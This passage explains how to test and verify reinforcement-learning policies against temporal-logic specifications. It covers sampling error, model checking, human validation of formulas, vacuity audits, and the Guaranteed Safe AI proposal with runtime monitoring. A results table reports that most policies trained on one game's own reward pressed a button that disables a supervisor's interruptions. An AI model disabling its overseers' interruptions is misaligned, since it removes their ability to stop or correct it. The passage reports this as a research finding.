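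The final test also needs runs that the designer did not use to choose the policy. Suppose the designer saves 20 versions of a policy, each with a 3% failure rate, and tests each one on 100 runs. Each version has only a 5% chance of succeeding on all 100 runs, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 62%. A designer who picks that version and reports its 100 successes will overstate how reliable it is.

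The same runs show whether the learned value is accurate. If the value is 0.93 and the robot succeeds in 2,790 of 3,000 runs, the value matches the measured success rate, which has a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. If the robot succeeds in only 2,550, the value is wrong, even if an 85% success rate is good enough for the job. Surrogate rewards and false solutions to the Bellman equation can both cause such errors.

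An accurate average can hide errors that cancel out. The value might be 0.93 at every starting point, while the robot succeeds 99% of the time when it starts near the dock and 87% when it starts far away. The designer should also compare values and success rates within separate groups of starting points.

### What a finite run can settle

Counting successes assumes that each run has a clear result. For many formulas, a finite run may not be enough to determine one:

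| Formula | Can a finite run confirm it? | Can a finite run refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| G safe | No, the robot could become unsafe later | Yes, at the first unsafe step |
| F goal | Yes, when the robot reaches the goal | No, the robot could still arrive later |
| (not pit) U dock | Yes, when the robot docks | Yes, when the robot falls into the pit first |
| G F a (visit A infinitely often) | No | No |
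| Dock within 50 steps | Yes | Yes |

Suppose the designer stops each of 1,000 test runs of the docking robot after 500 steps. By then the robot has docked in 930 runs, fallen into the pit in 20, and is still travelling in 50. Its success rate in this sample is between 93% and 98%, depending on how the unfinished runs would have ended. The designer should report that range, or run those 50 for longer.

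Longer runs do not solve the problem for G safe. Suppose a robot stays safe in 3,000 runs of 500 steps each, or 1.5 million steps in total. A robot with a one-in-a-million risk of failure on every step has a 22% chance of passing this test. But it will almost surely fail eventually, so its probability of satisfying G safe is 0. The test supports the narrower claim that the robot stays safe for 500 steps in at least 99.9% of runs. To claim more than this, the designer needs an argument about the environment, for example that nothing can go wrong once the robot has docked and switched itself off.

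### Calculating instead of sampling

A model checker can replace sampling if the designer knows the transition probabilities and the model is finite and small enough. Once the policy is fixed, only chance determines what happens next, and the checker computes the satisfaction probability by solving a set of linear equations.

For example, suppose a trained robot is on an icy ramp. On each step it reaches the dock with probability 0.05, slides into the pit with probability 0.001, and otherwise stays on the ramp. Its probability $x$ of docking safely satisfies

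$$x = 0.05 + 0.949x, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{0.05}{0.051} \approx 0.98.$$

If the designer tested the same robot for 50 steps per run, about 7% of the runs would be unfinished. The calculation covers infinite runs, so it leaves none unfinished and has no sampling error. It also works for G safe and for endless patrols.

This is one reason Bansal, in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, argues that logical specifications make testing and verification easier. The designer can give a model checker the same formula used to train the robot. In *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, Bacchiani (2026) used exact calculation in small environments to compare each learned policy with the best possible one. For larger environments, Bacchiani suggests sampled estimates with confidence intervals. Exact methods would then be most useful for small safety-critical parts of a system, such as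 a component that blocks dangerous actions.

Even an exact answer applies only to the model. If the real ramp is icier than the modelled one, the robot's true probability of docking may be well below 0.98.

### Can people validate a formula?

Sampling and model checking both test whether the robot satisfies the formula. Someone still has to judge whether a robot that satisfies it will do what its users want. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic (for System Validation)* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people can make this judgement for formulas in signal temporal logic.

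The 62 participants included members of the public and people from formal-methods research groups. After instructions and practice questions with feedback, each participant saw 30 starting positions in a game of capture the flag on a grid. A blue agent had to fetch a flag and bring it home without meeting any of the red agents, which never moved. Each position came with a formula that restricted the blue team's movements. Participants had to decide whether every plan the formula allowed would win the game and, if not, whether it allowed a losing plan or no plan at all.

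On average, participants answered 45% of the questions correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give about 33%. Half of the formulas were valid, so always answering "valid" would have given about 50%.

Participants tended to answer "valid", so they were usually right about valid formulas and usually wrong about formulas that allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Wrongly answering "valid" is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting a valid formula, because it leads people to approve a formula that permits failure.

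Some questions showed the raw formula, others an indented English version or a decision tree. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats, so the notation was not the main obstacle. Many participants preferred the English version but did no better with it. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar with formal methods were very confident, whether they were right or wrong.

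The game was new to all the participants, and even experts rarely validate formulas by hand, so engineers working on a familiar system might do better. But the study tested a claim that other researchers had assumed. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal-logic specifications as interpretable, and none had tested this on anyone but its own authors.

People seem much better at judging a single trajectory than at validating a formula, as the surveys by Greenman and colleagues showed. To validate a formula, a person has to consider every trajectory it allows, including ones no one would think of. Several tools therefore let people check a formula through examples.

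*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, which generates an example that satisfies a given formula. If the example shows a car doing something the user meant to rule out, the formula is wrong. The researchers used the tool to write formulas for dangerous traffic situations and found it useful even though they had a background in logic.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a way to learn a formula from a user's judgements of example runs, so the user does not have to read or write any formulas. A user might accept a run in which a robot picks up a parcel and then delivers it, and reject one in which both happen at the same step. The program finds two formulas that fit these answers, shows the user a run that satisfies only one of them, and discards every formula that conflicts with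 the user's answer. If each answer ruled out half of the candidates, 20 answers would be enough to choose among a million. However, the right formula has to be among the candidates, and a wrong answer can eliminate it.

Examples can also help people understand what a policy does. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) tested ASQ-IT, a system that lets users describe a behaviour, expresses the description as an LTLf query, and shows them when the agent behaves that way. In a driving environment, people with no training in logic could mostly choose suitable queries and understand the results, although some confused "behind" with "in front of" or ignored constraints on the agent's behaviour. ASQ-IT can show users when the car changes lanes in front of another car, but they still have to work out why.

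### Which clauses made a difference

A policy can satisfy a formula without ever facing the situation that one of the formula's clauses covers. A clause holds vacuously on a run if it played no part in the run's success. For example, the parcel robot's recharge clause holds vacuously when the battery never runs low.

Bacchiani studied this in a version of FrozenLake, the grid world with holes in the ice. The formula was

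F goal and G (not hole) and G (act implies F reset).

The last clause means that if the agent enters a square marked "act", it must later visit one marked "reset". Two routes reach the goal in eight moves. One passes through "act" and then "reset", while the other avoids "act". Both satisfy the formula and earn the same return in the original game.

To test whether the reset clause mattered on a run, Bacchiani replaces "reset" in the formula with "false" and checks the run again. The clause then becomes G (not act). The route that avoids "act" still satisfies the new formula, so it did not depend on the reset, while the other route violates the formula. A policy's vacuity score is the share of its successful runs on which the clause made no difference.

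Bacchiani trained 50 policies with each of three rewards: the game's own reward, a reward for satisfying the formula by the end of the run, and that reward with potential-based shaping. The audit compared each policy's vacuity score with the average for policies that had almost the same satisfaction probability and return. Scores were 0.24 above that average with the end-of-run reward and 0.17 below it with shaping. The game's own reward made no clear difference. Policies with similar satisfaction probabilities and returns therefore differed in whether they had ever used the reset clause, and the training reward affected how often this happened.

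This result held up with a second learning algorithm and different training settings, but it comes from one small grid world. Elsewhere, Bacchiani found other reasons why a satisfaction probability can be misleading or incomplete:

| Environment | Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi with a maintenance rule | Every policy avoided the situation that triggers the rule | No test of whether the taxi would follow the rule |
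| Office with coffee and mail | All policies succeeded, and each collection order went unused in about half of them | The order varied, but not clearly because of the reward |
| Button that disables a supervisor's interruptions | With the game's own reward, 47 of 50 policies pressed it; with either formula-based reward, none did | The game's reward conflicts with the formula |
| Grid with colours to visit in order | Shaping produced a successful policy in 28 of 28 attempts, and the other rewards in none | The task was possible, but two of the rewards failed to teach it |

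In the environment with the button, the policies that never pressed it had a satisfaction probability of 0.5. That was the highest possible, because chance sometimes prevented the agent from reaching the goal. A reviewer who saw only the 0.5 might have blamed the training.

Bacchiani recommends preferring policies that exercise the clause, or retraining the agent until it does. This makes sense when the clause is about a situation the agent can't always avoid, but for other clauses, the best behaviour is to avoid the situation. A parcel robot that never lets its battery run low is better than one that runs it down and then recharges. Bacchiani also suggests adding tests that force the triggering situation, which works in both cases. For example, the designer can start some test runs with the battery at 15% and check whether the robot goes to its charger.

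Another test is to remove the clause, retrain the agent and see whether its behaviour changes. Bacchiani proves that this can mislead, because a policy that is certain to satisfy the full formula is also certain to satisfy the formula without the clause, and so is optimal for both. If the agent takes a different route after retraining, it may only have chosen a different one of several equally good policies. In a fairer test, one group of agents had to visit "act" and another had to avoid it. All 50 agents in each group learned their own task, and the two groups behaved very differently, which shows that changing a formula can change what an agent learns.

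A vacuity audit explains more than a success rate does, because it shows which requirements affected the outcome of a run. It does not explain individual actions. For example, Bacchiani's audit can show that a policy avoided "act", but not what in the network caused it to.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a much more ambitious use of formal checking. They argue that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence in powerful AI systems, because testers may miss rare failures and conditions change after release. They want developers of such systems to provide a quantitative safety guarantee, as the makers of other safety-critical technology have to. The guarantee needs three components, which the docking robot can illustrate on a small scale:

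| Component | What it has to provide | Docking robot |
|---|---|---|
| Safety specification | A mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable, including how much risk | (not pit) U dock, with probability at least 0.99 |
| World model | A description of how the system affects everything relevant to the specification, including what is uncertain | An MDP with a range of possible slip probabilities |
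| Verifier | A proof or bound that others can check | A model checker's result |

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide. On their 0-to-10 scale for verifiers, improvised tests are at level 1 and a proven upper limit on the probability of failure is at level 9. On their 0-to-5 scale for world models, a trained simulator that nobody can inspect is at level 1. A specification in temporal logic can use a neural network to interpret propositions that are hard to define by hand. This makes the specification easier to write, but brings back the problem of unreliable labels.

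The main objection is that the world model may be wrong. A proof that a robot is safe in the model is no protection against a wet floor that the model leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can take such errors into account. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ on each of $n$ steps, a policy proven safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

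$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, this is 0.99 over 100 steps but only 0.37 over 10,000. The designer also has to know $\epsilon$, and finite data may not be enough to estimate how often rare errors occur.

The model can instead allow a range of possibilities. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* explains that the model does not have to be exact as long as the truth lies within the range. If the short route to the dock fails between 5% and 20% of the time, a verifier can guarantee a success rate of at least 80%. A wider range is more likely to include the truth but gives a weaker guarantee, and a range of 0% to 100% guarantees only a success rate of at least 0%.

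This approach is easiest to apply to a machine in a controlled space and hardest where people are involved. One commenter on the post asked how anyone could build such a model of human psychology. Another, who had attended the workshop where the proposal took shape, called it "vaporware" and said he wanted to see a demonstration. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees in its research agenda but acknowledges that they are still hard to build.

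Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but they may still be false. Tests on a real robot have the advantage that the real floor affects the result even if nobody thought to model it, but they cover only the situations the designer tried.

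Learning the model from data might reduce the work. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a predictive model as they act and build a simpler version of it for formal verification. Its argument relies partly on earlier work in which researchers could measure the error from this kind of simplification. But Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that accurate predictions do not make a world model safe, since errors in observation, memory or planning can also lead to unsafe decisions. A model that predicts 99.9% of a robot's moves correctly could still mispredict every move at the edge of the pit.

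*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* therefore recommends monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a simpler, more cautious controller if observations differ from the model's predictions. The guarantee depends on the model being right, and monitoring checks this. That answers the commenter who wanted a demonstration, who liked the idea of monitoring but objected that it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. If the model allows the docking robot to slip on 1% of its moves and it slips on five of the first 20, the monitor can stop it. This works only if the robot survives the first few slips, so the cautious controller may have to take over well before the robot reaches the pit.
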